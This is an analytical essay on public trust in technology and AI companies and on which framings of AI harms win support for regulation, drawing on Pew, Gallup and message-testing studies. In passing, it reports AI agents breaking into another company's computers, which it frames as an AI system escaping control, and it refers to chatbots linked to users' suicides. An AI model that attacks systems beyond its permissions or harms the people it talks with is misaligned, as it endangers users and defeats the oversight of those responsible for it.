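Technology companies' leaders also rate poorly. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found in a November 2026 survey that 33% of US adults had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, adds that only 4% had a great deal of confidence, while 22% had none at all. By comparison, 75% had confidence in the military, 71% in the police, 52% in journalists and 32% in elected officials.

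Business leaders in general scored 38%, five points higher than technology leaders. Pew asked about the two groups in different halves of its sample, and the margin of error for the technology half was about 2.6 points. If the other half had a similar margin, the gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. So being in technology seems to make a business leader slightly less trusted.

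In another series of surveys, Pew asked whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. Positive answers fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, and negative ones rose from 17% to 33%, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*. Technology companies were still rated better than banks, for which Pew Research Center found equal shares of positive and negative answers in 2019, at 39% each.

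Complaints about political power are more widespread. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power in Politics* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 69% of Americans said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, and 6% said they had too little. For news organisations, the figures were 55% and 14%.

### Party and age

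In 2015, 72% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019, those shares had fallen to 44% and 54%, according to UPI (2019). Suspicion of censorship may be one reason. UPI cites an earlier Pew survey in which 72% of Americans thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views.

By June 2026 the party order had reversed, and Gallup found that Republicans had more confidence in large technology companies than Democrats did. Some of that difference probably reflects Donald Trump's presidency rather than opinions of the companies, because people tend to think better of institutions when their own party holds the presidency. When Trump returned to office, Republicans' average rating of all 25 business sectors rose by nine points to 42%, while Democrats' fell by six to 35%. The opposite happened under President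 Biden. Pew Research Center's *Republicans grow more critical of big corporations, banks, other institutions* (2021) found that Republicans' views of several institutions had become more negative in two years, while Democrats' views had often become more positive. A campaign that relies on Democrats' current distrust of technology firms could lose some of it at the next change of president.

Complaints about political power depend less on party. St. Aubin reports that 71% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats said in 2026 that social media companies had too much political power. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024), a Pew report, shows that Democrats had gradually caught up, with their share rising from 63% in 2020 to 74% in 2024 while Republicans' views changed little. By contrast, Republicans were 34 points more positive than Democrats about oil and gas in August 2025, the widest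 party gap that Gallup singled out.

The evidence on age is more about AI itself than the companies that make it, and the pattern differs between the United States and Britain, the two countries with figures. In the United States, nearly half of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In Britain, older people worry more. A December 2025 survey for *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion about AI, found that 78% of people aged 55 and over were concerned about AI's future, compared with 63% of those aged 18 to 24. The questions differ enough to explain some of this, since a young person can worry less about AI's future and still think it does more harm than good today.

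In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes were more worried about its effects.

### Whether opinion of "technology" applies to AI developers

Most of these questions leave out the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, or group them with many others. Google and Meta are large technology companies that also run social media platforms. OpenAI and Anthropic became well known much later, through chatbots. A person who says "large technology companies" can't be trusted may not be thinking of OpenAI or Anthropic. The table lists what each survey asked about.

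| Subject of the question | Result | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| The computer industry | 59% positive | August 2025, US |
| Large technology companies | 20% have high confidence | June 2026, US |
| Leaders of technology companies | 33% have confidence | November 2026, US |
| Social media companies | 69% say too much political power | June 2026, US |
| Businesses that use AI | 27% trust them to use it responsibly | 2026, US |
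| AI developers | 33% think they have the public's interests and safety in mind, 42% think they do not | June 2025, five countries |

The table's figures for technology leaders (33%) and technology companies (20%) are not comparable, because Pew and Gallup count confidence differently. Pew includes people who have a "fair amount" of confidence, while Gallup leaves out the 38% who have "some". The gap is even larger for business in general, with 38% confident in business leaders on Pew's question and 17% in big business on Gallup's. Only comparisons within one survey are safe, and even those disagree slightly, with technology a little ahead of big business in Gallup's survey and a little behind business leaders in Pew's.

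The question about AI developers is the most relevant to campaigners. In the Seismic survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, developers had a net rating of −9, with more critics than defenders. A quarter of respondents took neither side, and a campaign or a company's advertising might still persuade them. Insofar as two such different surveys can be compared, developers face much less hostility than Americans have shown towards oil or drug companies on Gallup's question.

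Some of this distrust could come from what people think AI will do rather than from what they know about its makers. In the same survey, only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. A better test would ask one random group about "technology companies", another about "AI developers", and others about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta by name, with identical wording for each. Campaigners could then see whether an attack on "Big Tech" would also affect views of Anthropic, and whether naming Meta adds anger unrelated to AI.

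Trust in AI developers is also linked to views on regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023, called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), to study support for softer measures, such as slowing development, and stronger ones, such as banning advanced systems. Support for restrictions was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among people who trusted the government more.

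The AIMS survey can't show that damaging a company's reputation would create support for a law. People who already want AI banned may distrust AI companies for that reason, or a general suspicion of technology may cause both opinions. Bullock and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern elsewhere. People who trusted the fuel industry tended to oppose rules on petrol supply, and people who distrusted industry tended to support limits on fossil fuels.

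The link with trust in government raises a problem for anti-corporate campaigners. They often say that companies have bought the politicians who should be regulating them. People who believe this may trust companies less, which should increase support for regulation, but they may also trust the government less, which should reduce it. The second effect appears to have limits in Britain. In *UK Compass*, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, yet 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe.

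### What may set technology firms apart

One common explanation for technology's better image is that people use its products every day and like them. Social media only partly fits this explanation. Pew Research Center's *Community and connection online* (2026) reports that 58% of Americans call social media an important way to follow the news, while 64% think it is bad for democracy. Use alone doesn't protect an industry's image, since Americans have rated the oil and pharmaceutical industries badly even though most depend on petrol and medicines.

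People may resent what they have to pay for and forgive what is free or fun. This would fit the link between the oil industry's ratings and petrol prices, and many people use chatbots without paying. In *UK Compass*, 31% of those who had used AI tools were excited about AI, compared with 11% of those who had not. But people who were already keen on AI are more likely to have tried it, so the survey doesn't show whether using a chatbot makes anyone like the company behind it.

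Another explanation is that people object more to the companies' power than to faults in their products. Chatbot users may have no complaint about the answers they get that compares with a smoker's complaint that cigarettes made him ill. The survey results on political power support this explanation, and so do British views on who gains from AI. In *UK Compass*, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% thought it would benefit the working or middle class. When asked who would benefit, a woman in one of the focus groups said, "Not us. Just the billionaires."

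Still, people complain about the power of other industries too, and 55% say the same of news organisations. People also complain about AI products. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, drew far more public attention to AI than warnings about extinction had. If more cases like his came to light, the public could start to see AI companies more like the makers of a dangerous product.

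Famous founders might also affect how the public sees technology firms. Many people can name Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, but probably very few can name the head of a drug company. Campaigners can put a well-known chief executive's face on a leaflet, but he also has fans. Technology leaders trail other business leaders by five points, which suggests that fame isn't helping them much. Pew's question named nobody, so the result doesn't show that fame caused the gap.

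Left and right may dislike the same firms for different reasons. Oil divides Americans by party, so attacking oil companies pleases one side and annoys the other. Attacking the political power of social media companies can appeal to both, although some voters may be worried about censorship and others about monopoly. Similarly, in Britain, *UK Compass* found that "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only description of AI regulation it tested that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the populist-right Reform UK. But the two groups disagreed about the state. Former Labour voters who still trusted government to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who had lost that trust tended to move to Reform.

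Surveys document parts of all four explanations, but none tests any of them as a cause. Researchers could test three of them with simple experiments that randomly vary whether a message names a company or its founder, whether the complaint is about power or a harmful product, and whether readers have just been reminded of something useful the company makes. Testing the fourth would only require a follow-up question asking people who distrust a company why they do.

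### Lessons from campaigns against other industries

Several tactics from older campaigns work less well against technology firms, because people like them better than the industries those campaigns targeted. One is using the industry's name as an accusation. "Big Oil" works as an insult for people who already dislike oil, but many readers of a leaflet attacking "the technology industry" would be fond of the technology they use. Campaigners would do better to name particular companies and say what they did and how much they spent on lobbying.

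Campaigners and sympathetic journalists often compare AI companies to oil companies. The comparison probably works well on Democrats, but Republicans think much better of the oil industry than Democrats do. They may take the comparison as a sign that the campaign sides with Democrats, or even as a compliment to the AI companies. Nobody appears to have tested this on voters.

Asking people to give up the product is also harder with AI. Anti-smoking campaigners could tell smokers that quitting would save their lives, and most shoppers who distrusted seed companies had never bought seed from them. Someone who uses a chatbot for work would lose something by stopping and gain little personally. A boycott has some room to grow, since more than four in ten British adults say they deliberately limit their use of AI. But a campaign that makes users feel accused could lose people who would support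 tighter rules on the company.

Distrust of an industry seems to go with support for regulating it, for oil and AI companies alike, though no survey has shown which opinion comes first. A good reputation can also disappear quickly, as it did for technology companies between 2015 and 2019. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, happened during that decline, but the survey results can't show how much of it the scandal caused.

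An industry's reputation can also recover. The ratings of pharmaceuticals and of oil and gas each rose by eight points in a single year, so campaigners who rely on an industry's unpopularity may have only a short time to get a law passed. They also have to say who would enforce that law. If an attack on AI companies convinces readers that every regulator works for the industry, they have little reason to ask for regulation. A demand for independent inspectors with no financial ties to the companies may therefore appeal more to this public than a general call for the government to step in.

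## Whether criticism of companies draws wider support than criticism of capitalism

Americans think much better of capitalism than of big business. A campaign that blames companies for the dangers of AI therefore has more potential supporters than one that blames capitalism, though it might not win over more people. The most closely related experiments tested political labels, messages against the tobacco and gambling industries, and ways of explaining AI.

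### Opinion of capitalism and big business

Since 2010 Gallup has asked Americans for their image of five economic concepts. Saad (2026), in *Socialism's Positive Rating Tops 40% for First Time*, gives the results for August 2026. Small business was by far the most popular, with 95% viewing it positively. Socialism reached 43%, having never exceeded 39% before. Capitalism has lost six points since 2010, when it stood at 61%, and free enterprise has lost nine. Big business has lost 14, and only 35% now view it positively, according to GZERO Media's *Are Americans warming to socialism?*

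The table shows positive views by party. Single figures are from August 2025 and come from Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.* Where a cell has two figures, the second is from August 2026. Several of the 2026 figures come from an article about the survey in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, *ABD’de sosyalizme destek rekoru kırıldı*.

| Positive view of | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
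|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | 54% → about 55% | 74% | 51% | 42% → 35% |
| Big business | 37% → 35% | 60% → 62% | 36% → 32% | 17% |
| Socialism | 39% → 43% | 14% → 14% | 37% → 45% | 66% → 65% |

In 2025, capitalism was more popular than big business by 14 points among Republicans, 15 among independents and 25 among Democrats. But most Republicans also liked big business, so only a minority of them would already agree with a leaflet against "big business". Criticism of companies' political power would probably appeal to more Republicans, since both parties already object to the political power of social media companies.

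Age divides people on capitalism and socialism almost as much as party does. Among adults aged 18 to 34, 57% view socialism positively and 43% view capitalism positively. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures are 34% and 65%. Thomson-Deveaux (2025) reports in *Being called a ‘capitalist’ is the new ‘socialist’ among young people* that only 31% of Democrats under 50 had a positive view of capitalism in 2025, down from 54% in 2010, while older Democrats' views had hardly changed. An anti-capitalist message would therefore offend few people at a meeting of young Democrats, which could mislead organisers about how other audiences would receive it.

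### Why people distrust big business and defend capitalism

A hardware shop owner who supports capitalism may still want a giant retailer broken up, because she thinks its monopoly has destroyed the competition that a market needs to work.

Many Americans seem to reason this way. In Gallup's *How Americans View Capitalism, Socialism and Free Enterprise*, people described in their own words what they liked and disliked about one of the three systems. The survey covered 2,020 adults in late 2025, according to Infobae's *Ni capitalismo ni socialismo* (2026), so about 670 people answered for each system.

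| Drawback that people named | Capitalism | Free enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, or benefits for the rich at others' expense | 23% | 9% |
| Greed, profit-seeking and other ethical concerns | 24% | 22% |
| Corporate power, monopolies and market abuse | 21% | 24% |
| Exploitation of workers and consumers | 12% | 17% |

Americans complained about corporate power as often when Gallup asked about free enterprise, which 81% viewed positively in 2025, as when it asked about capitalism. Republicans, independents and Democrats all named corporate power or unethical behaviour as the biggest drawback of free enterprise. Complaints about inequality were far more common when the question was about capitalism, with 29% of Democrats but only 13% of Republicans making them. A message about corporate power can therefore appeal to people who admire markets, while one about capitalism brings up inequality,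 which divides the parties.

The word "capitalism" also affects opinion. In 2026, 65% of Democrats viewed free enterprise positively but only 35% viewed capitalism that way, although the two terms describe much the same economy.

These ratings cannot show which message would persuade more people. Gallup asks for an image "off the top of your head" and doesn't mention AI. Persuasion also depends on how many people change their minds, not on how many already agree. Suppose 60% of readers want strict rules on AI, mostly because they distrust the companies. A leaflet attacking the companies would repeat what those readers already believe and might convert nobody else, while one attacking capitalism might annoy most readers but still convert a few who had never thought about why the companies were racing.

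### Why the choice of culprit might matter

One argument for blaming companies is that people get angrier at a culprit they can identify. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people punished an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent unidentified one, even when they learned nothing useful about him. But those wrongdoers were individuals, and a company is less concrete than a person, so the effect may be stronger for a leaflet about a named chief executive than for one about "AI companies".

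People may also blame a different culprit from the one campaigners want. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), people tend to see AI as an objective tool and, when it does harm, to blame whoever misused it rather than the companies or the market that produced it. The institute, an American think tank that tests how to communicate about social issues, calls this common way of thinking "bad actors, not rigged systems". If this is right, campaigners have to overcome the same habit whether they criticise companies or capitalism, but criticism of capitalism is further from how people already think.

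Another explanation is that people take political labels as signs of which party a speaker supports. Someone who hears "capitalism is to blame" may conclude that the speaker is a socialist, and so a Democrat, before hearing anything about AI. In a YouGov poll of 1,100 US adult citizens, 33% thought all or most Democrats in Congress supported socialism. Only 27% said they would ever vote for a socialist, and 45% said they would not.

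Americans apply the word "socialism" loosely. In the same poll, 65% counted free healthcare for all as socialism, and 47% of Democrats counted public libraries. A campaigner who blames capitalism may therefore not know what her audience thinks she wants instead.

The third explanation is system justification, the theory that people are motivated to see their social system as fair and legitimate, sometimes even when it works against them. The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed it in 1994. Listeners would then defend capitalism when it is attacked, but could accept criticism of a few firms because they could still believe that the system is sound and that those firms broke its rules.

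Irina Feygina, Jost and Rachel Goldsmith applied the theory to the environment in *System Justification, the Denial of Global Warming, and the Possibility of "System-Sanctioned Change"* (2010). People who strongly defended the system were more likely to deny environmental problems. That resistance disappeared when the researchers presented environmental protection as patriotic and as preserving the American way of life. AI campaigners might similarly say that a few companies are endangering a country that works well, and that inspections would protect it. The theory applies less to young Democrats, since most of them have already stopped defending capitalism.

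On all three explanations, the anti-corporate frame should draw wider support. The anti-capitalist frame could still mobilise more activism if it persuades fewer people but makes them more willing to act. Someone who comes to see AI as part of a larger injustice may connect it with her rent and her job, and keep campaigning after one company has apologised. She may also find allies in unions and socialist groups that already know how to organise.

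In 2025, Gallup found that 62% of Americans viewed big business negatively, and its figures imply that at most 46% viewed capitalism negatively. If the first group supported a campaign against companies and the second supported one against capitalism, the second group would, as a rough estimate, have to take action at a rate about a third higher to produce as many active people. That is a modest requirement, since a committed activist may do many times as much as a casual supporter.

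Blaming capitalism could also discourage action, because people may expect a petition to change what one company does but not to end capitalism. Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, avoids some of this problem by blaming rich people instead, as in the name of his 2025 tour, "Fighting Oligarchy". The tour drew huge crowds, which shows that such language can bring out his supporters. But they had chosen to come, and a tour called "Fighting Capitalism" might have drawn as many people.

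### Experiments with loaded labels

*Viewed from different Engels?* used surveys and an experiment to study how Americans react to the word "socialist". People had strong and polarised feelings about the label, but applying it to popular social welfare policies did not undermine support for them. If labels work mainly as party signals, support should have fallen.

That result is encouraging for campaigners who expect opponents to call their AI bill socialist. But the policies tested were familiar, and people may hold firmer views on them than on a new proposal such as licensing AI developers. The experiment also applied the label to the policies, whereas an anti-capitalist message about AI uses its loaded word to assign blame for the problem.

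Research on degrowth found a much larger effect of labels, but only when people saw the label without an explanation. Degrowth is the idea that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less, to stay within environmental limits while protecting people's wellbeing. *Assessing public support for degrowth* (Krpan, Basso and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in Britain and the United States. In the second, participants each read one of seven descriptions, assigned at random: the full proposal with no label, one of three labels with no explanation ("degrowth", "ecosocialism" or "wellbeing economy"), or the full proposal with one of those labels attached. LSE's *First comprehensive investigation shows large support for core ideas of degrowth* gives the levels of support across both studies.

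| What participants saw | Support in the UK | Support in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Full proposal, with or without a label | 74–84% | 67–73% |
| The word "degrowth" alone | 20–26% | 13–28% |

A majority still supported the full proposal when it carried a label, even "ecosocialism". Krpan and colleagues conclude that people can get over their dislike of the word "degrowth" once they learn what it means. Two of the four authors, Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis, are well-known advocates of degrowth and had reason to welcome that result, but random assignment makes it hard to dismiss.

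Most campaign messages are much shorter than the proposal these participants read. A placard that says "Capitalism will kill us all" gives passers-by little more than a label, while a ten-minute doorstep conversation could explain why competition makes companies cut corners. The degrowth results suggest that the loaded word would reduce support more on the placard, and that campaigners who want to criticise capitalism should explain the mechanism first.

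Other researchers compared degrowth messages with messages about green growth, the idea that a country can protect the environment while its economy expands. When the messages addressed people as citizens rather than shoppers, the degrowth messages led them to question economic growth more, while the green growth messages tended to win more support for environmental policies. An anti-capitalist message about AI might likewise change how people see the economy but win less support for the next bill in Parliament than another message would.

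### Campaigns against the tobacco and gambling industries

The best-known campaign to attack an industry was "truth", which the American Legacy Foundation launched in 2000 to stop teenagers smoking, using money from the 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies. Earlier advertisements had told teenagers that smoking was bad for them, but "truth" accused tobacco companies of lying to teenagers and trying to manipulate them. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking.

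Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the campaign in *Evidence of a Dose–Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (2005). Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. By comparing areas that saw many of the advertisements with areas that saw far fewer, the researchers attributed about 22% of the decline to the campaign, or about 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points.

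Blaming the industry also seemed to work better than asking teenagers to make a good choice. The tobacco company Philip Morris ran its own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", at the time. In an earlier survey, Farrelly and colleagues found that teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, while those who had seen the company's advertisements were more likely to say they might smoke within a year. Neither study assigned teenagers to advertisements at random, so other differences between places or viewers could explain part of the results.

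The "Truth" campaign is good evidence that an anti-corporate message can change behaviour on a large scale. But teenagers who resented the tobacco companies could defy them by refusing a cigarette, whereas people who resent AI companies have to write to a politician or join a group, because they can't stop a company from training a model on their own. The campaign also didn't test a message that blamed capitalism, which might have worked just as well or might have worked badly.

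The gambling industry prefers to talk about personal responsibility, in slogans such as "gamble responsibly". Spicer, Peixoto De Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *‘Gambling products are designed to be addictive’*, tested ten messages that challenge this account on 4,094 British gamblers. The three best came from existing campaigns. Participants found the messages believable and relevant to people harmed by gambling. Those suffering more harm themselves tended to find them more personally relevant. The message in the paper's title drew the most positive comments.

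Many participants still thought that gamblers were responsible for their own losses, much as FrameWorks found that people blame the user when AI does harm. Repetition may help, since participants saw the messages in random order and rated later ones more favourably. The researchers take this as a sign that the core message becomes more persuasive when people see it in several forms.

The study measured what gamblers thought of the messages, not whether they would support a law or sign anything. The winning message also blames the product's design, which falls between attacking executives and attacking the profit system. A comparable line about AI would be "chatbots are designed to keep you talking". That line suits campaigns about harm to children better than campaigns about loss of control, because nobody designs AI to get out of control on purpose.

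### FrameWorks' tests of AI messages

FrameWorks has tested messages about AI itself. Its research dealt mainly with bias, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods, and involved 8,255 Americans. FrameWorks ran 100 short interviews, six focus groups with 36 people in total, a pilot survey of 250 people and three survey experiments with 7,867. In each experiment, it randomly assigned participants to read one short message or none, then asked everyone the same questions.

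The research supplement includes the full text of all 32 messages. None contains the word "capitalism" or names a company, but eight mention profit.

| Experiment | Participants | Messages tested | Messages that mention profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,557 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 2,931 | 12 | 7 |
| Third | 3,379 | 14 | 1 |

A typical message from the second experiment complained that "private interests and profits are put above the public's best interests". Four more messages mentioned companies or corporations but not profit, and most of these demanded that companies be more open.

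Two messages in the third experiment nearly allowed a comparison between blaming different groups. Both said that a rigged system concentrates power and wealth, and both called for holding somebody accountable and regulating data. One blamed "the wealthy and powerful", while the other blamed big corporations that put profits over people. Neither blamed the profit system itself, and the wording differed in other ways too, since only the corporate version mentioned monopoly. The FrameWorks Institute published no result for either message.

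FrameWorks reported numerical effects only for messages that mention neither companies nor profit. The most relevant test compared two versions of a metaphor in which AI "echoes" society. The plain version said that AI echoes society's biases, and the other added that the powerful have lots of control and the rest of us have very little. Compared with people who had read nothing, readers of the version about power agreed 6.5% more strongly that biased generative AI causes harm. The plain version raised agreement by 1.75%, too little to distinguish from chance.

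This is slight evidence that talking about power helps. FrameWorks compared each version with no message but did not report whether the two versions differed reliably from each other. The outcome was also a belief about harm. FrameWorks asked about support for policies, such as letting citizens sue AI companies, and about whether a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes, but it published figures only for beliefs about AI.

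FrameWorks also recommends opening with the value of justice, which helped people in the experiments see that biased AI harms disadvantaged communities. The justice message included a complaint about private interests and profits, but the complaint probably doesn't explain this effect, because the messages about fairness and rights contained the same words and FrameWorks did not recommend them.

Its advice to treat AI as a question of social power is based on the second round of interviews, with 50 people in August 2024. Interviewers showed them different versions of a message about power. One blamed "powerful corporations" and two blamed "the powerful in our society". Participants became more likely to suggest systemic solutions, such as better regulation of the industry. Such interviews can show how people reason but not how much a message moves the public, particularly without a comparison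 group.

FrameWorks' example for campaigners begins with "a handful of powerful companies". The rest closely follows one of the versions that blamed "the powerful in our society", so FrameWorks appears to have changed the culprit after the interviews. The change may well be an improvement, but FrameWorks' research doesn't show that.

The FrameWorks Institute's guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), contains the same mixture. It recommends pointing out that control is concentrated in corporations, and shifting blame from individual bad actors to unjust systems. A campaign that followed it would criticise companies as part of an unfair structure without attacking capitalism by name. This is close to the AI Now Institute's position, and Gallup's figures suggest that many people who like free enterprise could accept it.

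The experiments are also old. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, and ChatGPT was released partway through. Few participants would have had an opinion of OpenAI, and none had heard of AI agents breaking into another company's computers. People who have since formed firm views of AI companies may be harder to influence, or more willing to believe serious accusations against them.

### A direct test

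None of these experiments compares the anti-corporate frame with the anti-capitalist one on AI, but such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could use the two invented messages quoted earlier, which differ only in whether they blame a handful of AI companies or capitalism. A third version that blames nobody could show whether naming a culprit helps at all. Random assignment would make the groups similar in party, age and prior worry about AI, so any reliable difference in their answers would come from whom or what the message blamed.

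The researchers should measure agreement and action separately. They could ask participants whether Parliament should decide which systems are too dangerous to build, and also offer everyone a real petition making that demand and count the signatures. The petition must use the same words for everyone, or differences in signing might come from its text rather than the message people had read.

The necessary sample depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose one message produces 50% agreement and the other 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is approximately

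n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.50 and 0.55, this gives 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. A test with three versions would need about 4,700 people. FrameWorks' third experiment had only about 225 people per message if it divided them evenly, enough to detect a gap of about 13 points on a yes-or-no question.

Detecting a difference in signatures takes a larger sample, because few people sign. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 6,700 people per group. With 1,560 per group, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 4% only if the signing rate reached a little over 6%. A study large enough to measure agreement could therefore miss a real difference in mobilisation, where the anti-capitalist frame might have its advantage.

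Comparing the parties also requires a larger sample. If the sample were half Republicans and half Democrats, detecting a five-point difference between the parties in the effect of blaming companies rather than capitalism would take about four times as many participants as detecting a five-point effect overall.

Testing each message without a rebuttal would still overstate support for both frames, because real campaigns face opponents. Researchers could then show half of each group an opponent's reply, such as a claim that the campaigners are socialists who want to wreck the economy. If support fell equally in both groups, campaigners would lose little by naming capitalism, since opponents would call them socialists anyway.

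## Which AI harms win attention, agreement and action

A campaign has to choose which danger to put first. An American test and a British one compared how likely different AI harms were to make people act. Extinction came last in both, but a different harm came first in each. Researchers have also found that reading about an AI catastrophe made people more worried and more willing to support rules than reading nothing. A message about extinction can therefore persuade people and still be a poor choice if a message about another harm would work better.

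### What people search for

Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches as a rough measure of attention. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk, but they have always been very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news reports linked chatbots to the deaths of a Belgian man, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer and 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the reports about Raine.

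These figures compare attention to the suicides, which gave reporters victims, grieving parents and a lawsuit to cover, with attention to the risk of extinction, which had so far produced open letters and a summit. The search data also end in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they can't show how the public responds when an AI system escapes control.

Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the coverage of Raine's death. If they are right, a story about one family led a few people to look up the larger danger, as campaigners who start with present harms hope. But the researchers warn that searches are volatile and may not predict lasting action.

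### Seismic's ranking of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. They tested which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, followed by those about inequality and mental health, with extinction last.

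The Seismic Foundation, which aims to raise public concern about AI, produced the study with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms, so they had a reason to welcome the result.

They used a method called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff, which works as follows:

1. The survey shows a person four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
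2. She picks the most compelling of the four and the least compelling.
3. She repeats this with new sets until she has answered 15 questions. By then she has seen each message three or four times.
4. The researchers compare how often people picked each message as best with how often they picked it as worst.

Each answer provides a lot of information. Suppose a person sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. Her two choices show which message she prefers in five of the six pairs, all but children versus weapons. She also can't call every message "very convincing", as people tend to do when a survey asks them to rate messages one at a time.

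Fifteen sets of four messages, shown to 1,063 people, make 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest score is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

In a hypothetical example, if people picked a message as best 1,240 times and as worst 532 times, it would score (1,240 − 532) ÷ 3,540, or +0.20. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

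The ranking is less secure than the large number of showings makes it look. The showings all came from the same 1,063 people, and each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower a whole theme's average. The mental health average fell sharply because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so that theme's high place depends least on wording.

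Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the claim in the paper's abstract that extinction was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality. Those aged 65 and over favoured messages about children and jobs, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to the oldest people and to Trump voters.

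A campaign that needs volunteers may care more about the people most likely to act than about the average person. In a separate five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 divisive questions. They recommend two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, fear for their own jobs and protest more than most people. "World Guardians" are more affluent and slightly older, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, so a message about a danger to everyone might suit them better than its overall rank suggests. The message test used a different sample, so it can't show whether this is true.

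### What a ranking leaves out

A best-worst ranking shows which messages people prefer to others, but not whether any message makes them act. Testing that requires a control group of people who read no message. The invented figures below show how much each message might raise or lower the share of people who sign a petition, compared with the control group.

| Message | If every message helps | If no message helps |
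|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +6 points | 0 points |
| Children | +5 points | −1 point |
| Extinction | +2 points | −4 points |

The ranking would be the same in both cases. In the first, a campaign that led with extinction would gain supporters more slowly than it could have. In the second, it would lose supporters, and switching to jobs would be no better than saying nothing.

The ranking also compares the 18 messages only with each other, so one had to finish last even if all were good. The order might have been the same if every message had been twice as powerful. And people had to predict what would move them, which is hard, while choosing between messages they would seldom see side by side in ordinary life.

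Trippenbach and colleagues found that in October 2025 most Americans considered messages on other themes more compelling than messages about extinction. They conclude that extinction is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", which is a broader claim than their results support.

### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial, published in March 2026, that came closer to measuring action. The group had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act against them. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

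The lab ranked the harms on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

Environmental harm's score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act against it. If it did, the 100 would mean that everybody would act against environmental harm. Such an index shows the order of the harms and the relative gaps between them, but not the absolute size of those gaps.

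The table shows two invented sets of results on a seven-point scale of willingness to act. Both produce the same index if the baseline is set to 0 and the strongest harm to 100.

| | Index | Small differences | Large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Extinction | 14 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Jobs | 58 | 3.29 | 4.16 |
| Environment | 100 | 3.50 | 5.00 |

Where the differences are small, a campaign would lose at most half a point by emphasizing the wrong harm, and it might have other good reasons to emphasize extinction, such as the honesty argument. Where they are large, the choice of harm could determine whether the campaign attracts any volunteers.

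The trial's ability to detect differences also depends on how many people read about each harm. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, Social Change Lab had planned eight groups for a study of this kind. If the trial also had eight equal groups, each would have contained about 430 people. By the formula given earlier for a direct test, that would be enough to detect a difference of about nine points in petition signing, but the trial could easily have missed smaller differences.

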